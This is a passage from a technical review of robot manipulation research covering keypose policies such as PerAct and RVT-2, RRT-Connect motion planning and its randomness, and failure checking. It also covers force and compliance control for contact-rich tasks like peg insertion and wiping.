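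The same problem could affect keyposes. A person may see a cup that the robot's depth camera misses because a box is in the way. The map would show no peak there, and the person might conclude that the policy had considered the cup and rejected it. Showing the point cloud with the map would make it clear that the camera had missed the cup.

NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a 2026 study that used an ordinary phone to show 58 people a mobile robot's goal, route and safety zone over a picture of the room. They then answered questions about what the robot would do and averaged 86.5%. The announcement gives no score for people without the display, so the result doesn't show how much the display helped. Following a route across a floor is also easier than judging the angle of a gripper.

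### Previews of learned policies

All of these displays show a planned or scripted movement that the robot could be expected to carry out. With a learned policy, people also need to know how often its choices are wrong. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gives them that information in words and numbers. Participants decided whether they would let a robot do a task at home, such as pouring corn from a bowl into a pan. They read that the robot estimated its chance of success at 80%, that it might spill the corn, and that it had succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts at a similar task, pouring milk.

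A viewer can use these figures to decide whether to start a task, and a drawn keypose to decide whether to allow one movement. The figures would also help the viewer check the keypose, since someone who knows that a policy often picks the wrong marker has a reason to look at the marker first.

In Chan and Kao's user study, people steered a dense policy through two tasks, putting a toy banana in a drawer and swapping two sponges between plates. One fixed correction wasn't enough, so users corrected the policy in a series of short bursts. They didn't have to predict anything, because they could wait until the arm started to go wrong. But steering this way means watching the whole task, whereas someone checking keyposes has to look only once per movement.

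### Letting software check

If people are slow or unreliable at checking poses, another model could help. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, trained a vision-language model to recognise failures and explain them. To create training data, a program altered successful RLBench demonstrations from 79 tasks at their keyframes and used the simulator's success test to find changes that made the task fail. This produced about 49,000 pairs of images and questions.

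The program created seven kinds of failure:

- The gripper reaches the object but doesn't close.
- The object slips out of the gripper on the way to the next keyframe.
- The gripper goes to a position that is slightly off.
- It turns to the wrong angle.
- It doesn't turn when it should.
- The robot does things in the wrong order, such as carrying a cube to a drawer that is still shut.
- The robot acts on the wrong object.

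A predicted keypose could already contain all of these except the slip, so the data look well suited to training a model that checks keyposes before the arm moves.

AHA, however, judges the latest step after the robot has carried it out, so it can prompt another attempt but can't prevent the first mistake. Its input is a grid of images with a row for each camera and a column for each keyframe, and steps that haven't happened yet are left blank. For AHA to judge a step in advance, software would have to draw the arm at the predicted pose and give AHA that picture. The World Action Agent system already draws such previews for its own model, but there seems to be no published test of AHA on them.

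At the task it was built for, AHA beat the next-best model, GPT-4o with examples in its prompt, by an average of 10.3% across several measures and three sets of failures, including real ones. Duan and colleagues also used AHA's explanations to improve three other robot systems, whose success rates were on average 21.4% higher than with GPT-4 models. GPT-4o is now old, and current general-purpose models may do as well without special training.

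A person can't predict every failure by looking at pictures of the poses. *SafeMimic* (2025) notes that motion planners can avoid collisions but don't account for contact problems, such as excessive force or a lost grip. Software can detect contact problems as they develop. *RAFAIL* (2026) uses a separate network to estimate, during a task, whether the robot is likely to fail. The policy it monitors outputs gripper poses and open-or-closed states. The policy also estimates task progress and which relationships between objects matter, and the failure predictor uses both estimates. Its warning comes after the movement has begun, so it may come in time to save a slipping mug but too late to stop the gripper from knocking one over.

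Another approach is to simulate the result. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model, a network that generates a video of the predicted outcome from one starting image and a sequence of actions. GPT-5 then classifies the video as a success or a failure. Across six policies with 90 sessions each, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones.

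The software would need the planner's path before it could check a keypose this way. The correlation also compares averages. If a policy failed in 30 of its 90 sessions and GPT-5 marked 30 different sessions as failures, the predicted success rate would be correct even though every warning to a viewer was wrong.

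## What the motion planner between poses hides

On the real robot, PerAct passed each predicted keypose to MoveIt, a widely used open-source package for controlling robot arms. By default, MoveIt planned the motion with RRT-Connect, an algorithm James Kuffner and Steven LaValle published in 2000. A person watching the score map could see where the gripper would end up, but not the route it would take, which RRT-Connect chose partly at random.

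### Two trees that grow until they meet

RRT-Connect searches through joint positions. For a seven-jointed arm, each joint position is a list of seven angles. Inverse kinematics first turns the keypose into one such list, the goal. The planner then grows two branching sets of positions, called trees, one from the arm's present position and one from the goal:

1. Pick a random joint position, q_rand, and find the nearest position already in the first tree, q_near.
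2. Take a small step of size ε from q_near towards the random position:

   q_new = q_near + ε · (q_rand − q_near) / ‖q_rand − q_near‖

3. If the arm would hit something, discard the step. Otherwise add q_new to the tree.
4. Grow the second tree towards q_new, step after step, until it arrives or an obstacle blocks it.
5. If it arrives, follow the branches back to both roots, which gives a complete path. If it doesn't, swap the two trees and start again.

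For an arm with two joints, suppose the nearest position is (10°, 20°) and the random one is (40°, 60°), which is 50° away. A 5° step toward the random position leads to (13°, 24°).

The first path is usually jagged. Software normally smooths it by picking two points on the path and joining them directly if nothing is in the way. Another program then sets the speed.

The planner samples different random positions each time it runs, so it produces a different path. If a box stands between the arm and a mug, the arm might go over the box on one run and around the side on the next. Smoothing straightens either route but rarely turns one into the other.

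RRT-Connect also stops at the first path it finds. *Just in time Informed Trees* (2026) compares it with several other planners, including some that keep improving their path until time runs out. In an eight-dimensional test with a narrow gap, the median cost of RRT-Connect's path stayed at 5.03, while that of BIT* fell from 2.69 to 1.95.

### One gripper pose, many elbow positions

A keypose doesn't determine where the Franka Panda's elbow goes. The arm has one more joint than it needs to set the gripper's position and orientation, so the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. The software chooses an elbow position before the motion planner starts growing its search trees.

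Suppose the upper arm and forearm are each 35 cm long and the wrist is 50 cm from the shoulder. The elbow must lie on a circle around the line from shoulder to wrist, with a radius of √(35² − 25²) = 24.5 cm. Joint limits rule out part of the circle, but two elbow positions for the same grasp could still be more than 40 cm apart, with one above the table and the other next to a lamp.

*Many-RRT* (Belmont, Christie and Netchaev, 2026) shows that the choice of joint configuration for a gripper pose can determine whether the planner finds a path at all. Inverse kinematics software normally returns one solution, often close to the arm's current position. Obstacles can make that solution unreachable, even when the arm could easily reach the same gripper pose with its elbow in a different position.

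Their planner grows trees from many solutions at once. In 500 simulated trials with a seven-jointed arm and a narrow passage, it always found a path within the limits of three seconds and 3,000 iterations. A planner similar to RRT-Connect that aimed for a single solution succeeded 57.2% of the time. Someone watching the arm fail with the second planner might wrongly blame the keypose.

RRT-Connect can't prove that no path exists, so it searches until a time limit and then reports a failure, and the arm stays where it is. Running PerAct again would most likely produce the same keypose, since the scene hasn't changed, but running the planner again might find a path because it would try new random positions. In simulation, a failed plan may end the episode, as it does in the evaluation of Hi3R-VLA.

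### Pouring between the same two poses

*Perceiver-Actor* gives pouring as an example of a task that depends on the path, because the container has to tilt smoothly at the right place. Suppose a gripper holds a glass 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall, filled with water to a height of 6 cm. In the first keypose, the glass is upright and 30 cm from a bowl. In the second, it is over the bowl and tilted by 90 degrees.

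If the glass moves slowly, water reaches the rim at the tilt θ where

tan θ = (height of glass − height of water) / radius = 4 / 4,

which is 45 degrees. On one path, the glass stays upright until it is above the bowl and then tilts. On another, it moves in a straight line and turns at a steady rate, so it reaches 45 degrees halfway and starts to pour onto the table 15 cm short of the bowl. The two paths have the same keyposes. Neither hits anything, so a collision check would accept both.

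A third keypose, with the glass upright above the bowl, would help if the arm moved in straight lines, because a straight movement between two upright poses can keep the glass upright. RRT-Connect doesn't guarantee this, because it accepts any collision-free joint position, including one with the glass upside down.

Speed matters too, and a keypose doesn't specify it. If the water is 1 cm from the rim, tilting the glass 14 degrees is enough to spill it. Braking also tilts the water's surface relative to the glass, by an angle whose tangent is the deceleration divided by gravity. Stopping from half a metre per second in a fifth of a second would therefore spill this glass on a level path, even without sloshing.

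Shridhar and colleagues report that the planner's randomness caused no major problems in their tasks, none of which involved carrying an open container of liquid. They suggest mixing learned and planned paths for tasks that depend on the route.

### One bit for the whole scene

A keypose policy can influence the path between poses only through the collision flag. In PerAct, this flag determines whether the planner avoids everything in the voxel grid or nothing.

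Pulling a drawer open requires turning off the collision-avoidance flag because the fingers are already touching the handle. A planner that had to avoid all contact would reject the arm's starting position and return no path.

PerAct's training loss penalises both kinds of error in the flag equally, although their consequences are very different. If the flag is wrongly on during the pull, the arm probably stays still and the task fails. If it is wrongly off during the approach, the planner ignores obstacles and may send the arm into a vase or the table.

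Even when the flag correctly turns collision checking off, it allows more contact than the task needs. The fingers have to touch the handle, but the flag also lets the elbow hit a lamp behind the arm. Planning software can often exempt a single pair of objects, such as the gripper and the drawer, from collision checks. That requires identifying which part of the scene is the drawer, and PerAct's voxel grid doesn't divide the scene into objects.

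The drawn gripper looks the same whether the flag is on or off, so a display should show the flag separately. A person could then question why the flag is off when the gripper is still 40 cm from the handle.

With the flag on, the planner can still miss obstacles because it checks only the surfaces the cameras recorded, and only at some points along the path. MoveIt's *OMPL Planner* explains that the software divides each movement into short segments for collision checking, and that the segment length greatly affects how reliable the result is. If the checks are 5 cm apart, a finger 2 cm wide could pass through a rod 1 cm thick without the planner detecting the collision.

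The planner can also miss collisions with a held object. *Path planning*, part of the guide to the Genesis robot simulator, tells users to attach the object to the gripper while planning, because the object can hit things too. Otherwise the planner checks only the bare arm, and a bottle hanging 20 cm below the fingers may knock cups off a table on a path that passed every check.

*Coarse-to-Fine Q-attention with Learned Path Ranking* (James and Abbeel, 2022) handles contact without requiring the policy to output a flag. For each keypose, the system generates 20 joint positions that reach it and plans a path to each with RRT-Connect, sometimes with collision checks switched off. It labels each path as hitting the scene or not. It also generates 20 random smooth curves, and a small network may add another path.

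Another network then scores all the candidates, and the arm follows the best one. This network learns by trial and error which paths succeed, so it can learn to allow contact where a task requires it. Having many candidates helps with tasks such as lifting a toilet seat, where many paths reach the seat but very few raise it. The running time was only 1.2 times that of the earlier system, partly because that system also planned several paths before taking the shortest.

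### No second look until the arm arrives

PerAct and RVT-2 take new images only when the arm reaches a keypose. RVT-2's network can make about 20 predictions a second, which is fast enough to use new images more often, but the system doesn't run it while the arm is moving.

Goyal and colleagues describe RVT-2 as closed-loop "at the frequency of key-points". Their evidence is the stacking test in which RVT-2 adjusted to a moved block, but this is a video of a single case, with no success rate. How well such a correction works also depends on when the block moves. If a movement takes three seconds and someone nudges the block after half a second, the arm spends the remaining two and a half seconds travelling to where the block used to be. The policy can still correct its aim if the arm was heading for a pre-grasp pose, but if it was heading for the grasp itself, the gripper closes on empty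 space before the policy gets another image.

Obstacles can also move. A hand that reaches across the table after planning has finished isn't in the scene the planner checked, so the collision flag gives no protection against it. Approval from the person at the screen doesn't either, because it was based on the old images.

*Perceiver-Actor* acknowledges that its actions don't easily suit dynamic tasks, which need continuous correction. It suggests adding a separate controller that uses camera images to steer towards each pose, or training a policy to predict either several poses at once or a target velocity. James and Abbeel say their system can't handle moving targets or moving obstacles, so ranking the paths doesn't remove this limit.

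### How much the planner's luck matters

Goyal and colleagues tested RVT-2 four times on each simulated task because RLBench's planner is random. The model and the 25 test episodes were the same each time, so a fully repeatable system would have produced identical scores.

The average score was 40% with no spread for inserting the peg, and 74.0% with a spread of 11.8 points for opening the drawer. Each run's score must be a multiple of 4%, so the four drawer scores were either 56, 72, 80 and 88% or 60, 68, 76 and 92%. Either way, the best run beat the worst by 32 points. Other small variations in the simulator may explain some of that gap, but it is larger than the gap between many of the policies in published comparisons.

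RLBench's planner is less random than plain RRT-Connect because it tries a straight line before searching at random. When Ma and colleagues turned off the straight-line step and supplied correct keyposes, the planner succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of their 11 tasks (reaching a target, lifting a saucepan lid and picking up a cup). It never succeeded on the other eight.

Those eight tasks include putting a knife on a chopping board, which involves no hinge or slide. When the arm moved in straight lines again, it completed that task 76% of the time and opened a door 64% of the time, even though the keyposes now came from PerAct and were sometimes wrong. In these tasks, the choice of path evidently mattered more than small errors in the pose.

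Inverse kinematics never failed in the random-search test, so every pose was reachable. The results don't separate attempts where the planner found no path from those where it found an unusable one. In the box task, for example, it found paths that the lid couldn't follow. The test comes closest to measuring a planner failure rate for RLBench, but it used a planner that the other policies didn't.

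### Does the benchmark flatter planners?

RLBench's planner-made demonstrations already favour sparse poses, and so does its screening of new tasks. James and colleagues built a tool that tries to generate several demonstrations of each proposed task and accepts the task only if path planning rarely fails. A planner can therefore do every task in the benchmark, given the designer's waypoints.

Some tasks are still difficult for a keypose policy. RLBench records how the demonstration produced each part of its movement, for instance by random search or by a smooth curve, but policies like PerAct don't use that record. The demonstration may have lifted a toilet seat along a suitable curve, while the policy must lift it using only the two end poses and a standard planner.

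The usual set of 18 tasks doesn't include the three that PerAct never completed with the normal planner: lifting the seat, opening the box and opening the oven. It shares only one task, opening the drawer, with Ma and colleagues' 11. Shridhar and colleagues chose tasks with at least two variations to test language, so there is no reason to think they avoided hard paths. Still, a planner's route is usually good enough for the tasks they chose. Scores above 90% on these tasks are therefore good evidence that a policy can find the right poses, but they only weakly support the claim that a robot needs nothing else.

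The demonstrations also contain some of the planner's randomness. The supplement to *Hierarchical Diffusion Policy* (2024) shows planner-made paths next to shorter ones from RK-Diffuser. Dense policies trained on RLBench have to learn from the planner's detours, while keypose policies discard them. This is another advantage of keypose policies that might not hold for demonstrations from a careful person.

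### A path that exists before the arm moves

People who favour planners can answer much of this by pointing out that a planner finishes the whole path before the arm starts, so the route is hidden from the viewer only because nobody has drawn it. Example code from Genesis plans a path of 200 points and receives the full list of joint positions before sending the first command.

Software could draw the arm, including the elbow, at ten or twenty of those points. It could also check things that people judge badly by eye. The joint angles at each point determine the gripper's pose, so a short program could find the glass's greatest tilt along the path and reject the path if the tilt exceeded a limit such as 20 degrees. It could just as easily measure the smallest gap between the elbow and the lamp, if the cameras had recorded the lamp.

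The arm must then follow the exact path that passed the check. If the software replans after a person approves the path, RRT-Connect will probably return a different one.

Rejecting bad paths works well when good ones are reasonably common. If one random path in ten keeps the glass level enough, 20 candidates give an 88% chance of at least one good path. When good paths are rarer, it is better to change the planner's objective. MoveIt's *OMPL Interface* lists planners that can minimise path length or mechanical work, or keep the arm as far as possible from obstacles. A path that stays well clear of obstacles is also easier for a person to approve, because the drawing needn't be so exact.

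Optimisation-based planners start from a rough path and adjust it to lower a cost, which can combine length, smoothness and closeness to obstacles. Given the same start and scene, such a planner can return the same path every time, but it may return a poor route on the wrong side of an obstacle. NVIDIA's planning library cuRobo reduces this risk by optimising many starting paths at once on a graphics processor.

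Optimisation doesn't always remove the randomness. *GPU-Accelerated Motion Planning of an Underactuated Forestry Crane in Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes a planner that finds a short collision-free path by random optimisation, then refines it so that the crane can physically follow it. In simulation it was much faster than methods based on random trees. A fixed random seed would make either kind of planner repeatable in simulation, but on a real robot the depth images differ slightly each time, which can change the path.

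### Constraints

A planner can also treat a requirement as a hard rule, such as keeping the glass within 5 degrees of vertical. Random sampling works poorly here because only about 1 in 500 random orientations is that close to upright, and every point on the path has to meet the rule. Constrained planners therefore adjust each random position until it meets the rule before adding it to the search tree.

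Planning can be slow when the constraints are strict. *TCBiRRT* (2026) tested planners on two robot arms in space whose movements are tightly coupled. Given 1,000 seconds, an established constrained planner called CBiRRT2 found a path in 25%, 18% and 2% of attempts in three scenes. The new method succeeded in at least 93% of attempts in each scene. Keeping a glass level with one arm is a far easier problem, but the figures show that adding a constraint can make a planner that nearly always works fail often.

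A bigger obstacle is that something has to supply the rule. PerAct's eight output values include no rule about tilt and don't indicate whether the glass is full. A programmer could write "keep containers upright" for a known set of tasks. For a hinged lid, the planner would need the position of the hinge. James and Abbeel avoided hand-written motions because such motions require that kind of knowledge about each object.

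### Preview or reaction

Learned policies that correct themselves as they move don't have a complete path to show in advance. A dense policy may have computed the next second of movement, but it will compute the rest from images the camera hasn't taken yet. Software can draw that second of movement, but it can't check whether the glass will stay level all the way to the bowl.

A planned path is easy to inspect because it is fixed before the robot moves, but this also means it can't adjust to changes. If someone moves the target bowl during execution, a reactive policy can follow it, while the planned path still ends where the bowl was. The same is true of ChainedDiffuser, although its path comes from a network instead of a planner.

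A separate program can stop an arm without knowing its path in advance, for example when the glass tilts too far or the elbow moves too fast. This works whether the commands come from a planner or a network, but the program acts only during the movement, so it can't offer a person a choice of routes beforehand. A robot could also carry the glass along a path that someone has checked, then switch to a reactive policy above the bowl.

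## Where sparse poses fail on contact-rich tasks

A robot can choose the right socket and still fail to plug in a charger because the predicted pose is a millimetre off, the arm twists the plug as it goes in, or it pushes too hard or too gently. Researchers call tasks like this contact-rich because success depends on forces or sustained touch. These problems have different remedies, so low scores on such tasks don't necessarily count against keyposes in general. Better prediction corrects the offset and a learned path prevents the twist, but neither controls how hard the robot pushes.

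### Missing by a millimetre

In RLBench's peg task, the arm picks up a square piece and fits it over a post of the requested colour. PerAct never managed this in its original test, and it never stacked the cups or hung them on their holder either. *Perceiver-Actor* explains that an error of a few centimetres or degrees can be impossible to recover from in these tasks. Later keypose policies did much better:

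| Policy | Insert peg | Stack cups | Screw in bulb | Hang cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct, original test | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| PerAct, released model retested | 5.6% | 2.4% | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| RVT | 11.2% | 26.4% | 48% | 4% |
| RVT-2 | 40% | 69% | 88% | 38% |

Act3D inserted the peg 27% of the time in its own version of the test. All these policies give a planner one keypose at a time, so the differences in their success rates can't come from the sparse format.

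PerAct's 1 cm voxels may not explain its failures on these tasks. Shridhar and colleagues had checked that the grid was fine enough, and C2FARM-BC, whose smallest voxels were less than half as wide, inserted the peg only 4% of the time and never stacked or hung the cups.

Part of PerAct's trouble was having to learn 18 tasks with one network. Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate PerAct for each of the three tasks it had never completed. In 25 episodes per task, it then inserted the peg four times (16%), hung the cups six times (24%) and stacked them eight times (32%). These are few successes, but they came without finer voxels.

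The detail available to the network probably mattered more than the spacing of its possible answers. RVT-2 gained most of its accuracy by zooming in. *SAM2Act* (2025), which combines image features at several resolutions, reports inserting the peg about 84% of the time, 44 percentage points more often than RVT-2. Li and colleagues credit detailed heatmaps for BridgeVLA's gains on precise tasks such as stacking cups. BridgeVLA's successor inserted the peg almost every time. Later policies fixed PerAct's failures at peg insertion while still using keyposes, so nearly all of those failures came from inaccurate prediction.

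Dense policies also struggle with insertion, and more frequent commands don't help much if the policy can't tell exactly where the hole is. *R3D* (2026) reports success rates for three stages of a different simulated peg task. A version of ACT grasped the peg 65% of the time, aligned it 23% and inserted it 2%. The best policy, R3D's own, reached 97%, 75% and 21%.

RLBench's precise tasks are also easier than they sound. The simulated cameras have no noise. RLBench counts a bulb as screwed in once it is inside the lamp's socket, and a jar as closed once the lid is on top and the gripper has let go, without checking whether the thread is tight in either case.

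Other precise tasks in the same simulator remained hard for longer. *FlowRAM* (2025) tested its policy on seven of them, including plugging in a charger and inserting a USB stick. Its success rate averaged 52.0%, well ahead of Act3D, RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor. RVT-2 had little success with the USB stick, probably because something blocked the cameras' view of the port, a problem that higher resolution can't fix.

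On a real arm, Goyal and colleagues trained RVT and RVT-2 with ten demonstrations of each insertion task and a single depth camera. They then gave each policy ten attempts per task:

| Task | RVT | RVT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 16 mm peg | 50% | 60% |
| Insert 8 mm peg | 40% | 50% |
| Insert two-pronged plug | 10% | 50% |

RVT-2 gained only one success on each peg task, so its only convincing improvement was on the plug task. Most of its remaining failures were small placement errors. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding a reactive policy for the final stage of an insertion and using force information to guide fine movements.

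Even a well-placed peg can get stuck. *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* (2026) lists friction as a main difficulty of insertion, along with blocked views and exact positioning. If the peg enters the hole at a slight tilt, it can press against both sides and jam. Pushing harder in the same direction may only wedge it more tightly.

### Correct poses, wrong path

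A door's hinge or a tight socket restricts how the gripper can move, and a more accurate endpoint doesn't keep the arm on the permitted path. Gkanatsios, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *3D FlowMatch Actor* on 13 simulated two-arm tasks. When their policy predicted keyposes and a planner moved the arms between them, 85.1% of attempts succeeded.

They then gave the planner the correct keyposes from the test recordings. Success rose only to 85.8%, so perfect pose prediction would have helped little. Even with these keyposes, the arms picked up a plate 59% of the time and straightened a rope 39% of the time. The researchers explain that the planner's movements didn't stay within the rope's limits.

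For single-arm tasks, the team trained 3D FlowMatch Actor to predict the path as well, using flow matching as π0 does. During training, software mixes a demonstrated path τ with random noise ε:

x = (1 − s)ε + sτ

Here s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished path. The network learns to estimate v = ε − τ, where ε is the noise and τ is the path, and at run time each of N steps subtracts v/N. Suppose the correct height at one point on the path is 10 cm and the random starting value is 20 cm. With perfect estimates, v is 10 cm, so each of five steps lowers the height by 2 cm until it reaches 10 cm. In practice, the network makes a new estimate at every step and can correct some of its earlier errors.

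The policy reached 85.1% on the two-armed tasks with five steps and 75.2% with one. The older diffusion method needed 100 steps to reach 85.0%. Using fewer steps, along with other changes, lets the policy make about 18 predictions a second, compared with one every two seconds for 3D Diffuser Actor.

The network outputs the next keypose and the path to it together, while ChainedDiffuser uses a separate network for each. Gkanatsios and colleagues tested it on eight tasks that earlier researchers had marked as hard for keypose policies with planners. They compared it with DP3 and PointFlowMatch, which predict movements without keyposes:

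| Task | DP3 | PointFlowMatch | 3D FlowMatch Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplug charger | 33.3% | 83.6% | 99% |
| Close door | 76.0% | 68.3% | 96% |
| Open box | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Open fridge | 4.3% | 31.9% | 70% |
| Take frame off hanger | 12.3% | 38.6% | 96% |
| Open oven | 0.3% | 75.9% | 99% |
| Put books on shelf | 3.7% | 68.8% | 99% |
| Take shoes out of box | 0% | 76.0% | 71% |
| Average | 28.5% | 67.8% | 91.3% |

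ChainedDiffuser averaged 84.5% on these tasks. The two policies without keyposes had five cameras to 3D FlowMatch Actor's two, but did worse than both systems that predicted a keypose and a path. This is evidence for adding a path to the keypose rather than replacing the keypose.

3D FlowMatch Actor's 91.3% average leaves out two of the ten tasks on which ChainedDiffuser was originally tested. The remaining eight follow PointFlowMatch's earlier selection, but 3D FlowMatch Actor did poorly on both omitted tasks. It wiped a desk successfully 37% of the time and put a cup in a cabinet 20% of the time, compared with 65% and 68% for ChainedDiffuser. Including both tasks would lower 3D FlowMatch Actor's average to 78.7%, slightly below ChainedDiffuser's 80.9%.

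The cabinet score was low largely because the cabinet usually hid the cup from the front camera. Training with an overhead camera raised success to 74%. The researchers report no similar test for wiping, which probably depends more on sustained contact than any of the other nine tasks do.

### Taking out and putting in

Gkanatsios and colleagues also ran the policy on a larger set of 74 RLBench tasks, where it averaged 90.3%. Some of these tasks come in pairs, in which the robot either removes an object or puts it in place:

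| Object | Take out or off | Put in or on |
|---|---|---|
| Charger | 99% | 60% |
| USB stick | 100% | 78% |
| Umbrella in a stand | 100% | 25% |
| Frame on a hanger | 96% | 50% |

The final part of the path is similar for insertion and removal, and the policy learns both from demonstrations. But an object being removed is already aligned with its socket, while an arm inserting one has to find the alignment. A loose fit removes most of this difficulty, as shown by the policy's 99% success rate at putting money in a safe. Learning the path seems to help the arm stay on course during contact, but it doesn't solve the problem of precise alignment.

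On a real two-armed robot, the team trained the policy to predict paths without keyposes and to update those paths as the robot moved. Trained this way, the policy often tried again after a failed grasp, which it didn't do when trained to predict keyposes.

The policy from Gkanatsios and colleagues lifted a ball in 85% of attempts, but closed a zip bag in only 10% and inserted a battery in 5%. The much larger π0 had the same scores on all three tasks. Gkanatsios and colleagues attribute some of the failures to blocked camera views and a 2 cm error in the robot's calculation of its gripper position. They also say the policy struggles with fine force control and extreme precision.

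### One pose, two forces

Suppose a robot has to wipe a table. Many robot arms can use a compliant controller, which acts like a spring between the gripper and its target:

F = K(x_target − x)

F is the force, x is the gripper's actual position and K is the stiffness of the spring. In free space, the gripper reaches the target and the force falls to zero. If the target is 1 cm below the tabletop, the table stops the gripper and the spring stays stretched.

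With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the gripper presses on the table with 5 N, about the weight of half a kilogram. At 3,000 N/m, it presses with 30 N, about the weight of three kilograms. The keypose and any drawing of it are identical in both cases. Such a difference in stiffness is realistic, as *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tests its controller at settings from 500 to 2,500 N/m.

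The spring also turns position errors into force errors. PerAct's rounding can move a target up or down by as much as 0.5 cm, so a target meant to be 1 cm below the surface could end up anywhere in this range:

| Depth of target below the surface | Force at 500 N/m | Force at 3,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 2.5 N | 15 N |
| 1 cm | 5 N | 30 N |
| 1.5 cm | 7.5 N | 45 N |

A full controller also damps the movement and can add a force directly. But according to *Wrench-ACT* (2026), most learned policies predict only the target position, so they produce force only when something stops the arm from reaching it.

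Poses taken from demonstrations may not produce even that force. When a person presses the gripper against a table, the gripper's recorded position stops at the surface. If the policy learns this position as its target, x_target equals x and the spring exerts no force.

This may be one reason Shi and colleagues warn that AWE might not suit forceful tasks, because it can choose only positions the arm visited. They give the same warning about torque-controlled arms. AWE can still handle some pressing, since its paper-towel task requires one arm to hold the roll down.

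Keyframe rules can also miss important contacts. *H-VLA* acknowledges this problem with its labels, which depend mostly on gripper changes. In wiping, for example, they don't mark when the cloth touches the table. *H-VLA* also describes contact-rich work as still challenging for its model, because such work requires precise local geometry, force interaction and contact dynamics.

Success rates can hide these problems. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the simulated test for inserting an HDMI plug checks only heights, orientation and one sideways coordinate, so a robot could pass while pushing hard enough to damage a real socket.

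### Controlling force and position separately

A common remedy is hybrid force-position control, which Marc Raibert and John Craig described in 1981. The controller sets the force in directions where a surface blocks the gripper, and the position in the others. To wipe a table, for example, it presses down with 5 N while following a path across the tabletop. The table's exact height no longer matters much, because the gripper moves down until it meets 5 N of resistance.

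The controller needs to know which way the surface faces, because pressing straight down on a sloping board would also push the cloth along the slope.

*ForceVLA2* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for controlling both force and position. If a policy outputs only positions and the arm follows them exactly, the surroundings determine the force, so the policy can't choose the two independently. The paper describes a vision-language-action model that outputs both and was more reliable than existing models of this kind on five real tasks.

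### Adding a force to the keypose

The smallest change to a keypose policy would be to attach a force limit to each pose. The single-demonstration method does something similar with short motions, such as sliding along a plane or turning. Its controller held forces of 5 N and 10 N across its full range of stiffness settings, so in the wiping example, a 5 N limit would cap the force at 5 N whether the stiffness was 500 or 2,500 N/m.

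A display could then show the gripper at the table with "5 N" beside it. The person checking it would still have to know how much force the object can withstand. Comparing the number with an everyday weight would help, but many people would probably find it harder to spot a wrong force than a gripper at the wrong drawer.

A policy could instead predict the stiffness along with the pose, as some adaptive-compliance methods do. Lower stiffness reduces the force error from a misplaced target but doesn't eliminate it. At 500 N/m, a half-centimetre position error changes the force by 2.5 N, half of the intended 5 N.

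Some evidence suggests that controlling force directly works better. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) trained a policy to choose between force and position control in each direction, and tested it on inserting fragile pegs when the hole's position was known only roughly. On a real Franka arm, the policy applied about 30% less force on average than policies that adjusted stiffness. They used reinforcement learning, however, so a keypose policy trained on demonstrations might not benefit as much.

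*Force2Act* (2026) plans poses and forces together for each action chunk. It predicts each force as a multiple of a changing scale, because a network that predicts newtons directly tends to repeat the forces in its demonstrations. If the scale is 4 N and the network outputs 1.25, the planned force is 5 N. A person could read this number, but a second network updates the force against the surface at every control step, so the robot might press harder or more gently than planned.

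### Leaving the last centimetre to touch

Another approach keeps the keypose but changes the controller that carries it out. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trains a small network in simulation on contact with only a spring, a flat surface and a rail. The network receives a movement command and the arm's recent states, and outputs target positions for the joints. It needs no force sensor or model of the object. When the side of a hole pushes against a peg, the arm can give way and let the hole guide the peg in.

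When the researchers tested this on a real robot with a 0.02 mm peg insertion, success rose from at most 22% to between 36% and 58%, and the estimated contact force fell by more than half. The arm still failed about half the time, but 0.02 mm is 1/500 the width of a PerAct voxel. Predicting a pose that precisely from camera images is unrealistic, so the robot also needs touch at this scale.

This design suits human checking because the command can still come from a planner or a keypose policy. A person could approve that commanded pose, and the controller would then make small adjustments on contact. The system would need to limit those adjustments to perhaps a few millimetres. Otherwise, the arm could slide into a neighbouring hole after the person had approved the right one.

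Simpler controllers can work in a similar way. In *ShapeForce* (2025), a robot with a soft wrist uses its camera to approach a whiteboard until the wrist's signal crosses a threshold. A standard feedback controller then keeps the signal at a second level while the arm wipes. Anyone can look up both values before the robot starts, but they may be hard to translate into newtons because the wrist's signal is only "force-like".

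### Policies that respond to force throughout

Other policies make force part of every action, which usually leaves less for a person to approve in advance. Wrench-ACT outputs the force and torque that the arm should apply, both in free space and in contact, so the robot doesn't have to switch controllers when the gripper touches something. But the output contains no destination, so a drawing could show which way the arm will push but not where it will end up.

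Measuring force doesn't guarantee that a policy will use it. Li (2025), in *Towards Dexterous Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Experts*, warns that just combining camera images and force readings can produce a policy that relies too heavily on one of them. Li's system, FACTR, uses a training schedule designed to make the network use the force readings. Researchers could test whether a policy uses force by changing only the force reading and seeing whether the movement changes, as with the waypoints that π0.5 ignored.

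The approaches differ in how much a person can check before the gripper touches anything:

| Approach | What a person can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Keypose with a planner | The target pose and gripper state | The route, unless someone draws it, and the force |
| 3D FlowMatch Actor with keyposes | The target pose and the path to it | The force |
| Keypose with a force limit | The target pose and the largest allowed force | How the object will respond |
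| Keypose with a reflex controller | The target pose | Small movements during contact, and the force |
| Force2Act | Planned poses and forces for the next chunk | The force after each adjustment |
| Wrench-ACT | The planned forces and torques | Where the gripper will end up |

Some of these could be combined. To plug in a charger, a person could approve a keypose just in front of the socket, a direction of insertion and a force limit of 10 N. A reflex controller could then guide the plug in by touch. The person would know where the plug started and how hard the arm could push, but not the plug's exact path over the last centimetre. If the plug needed 20 N, the arm would stop before it was fully inserted, and the person could decide whether to raise the limit or check for a bent pin.
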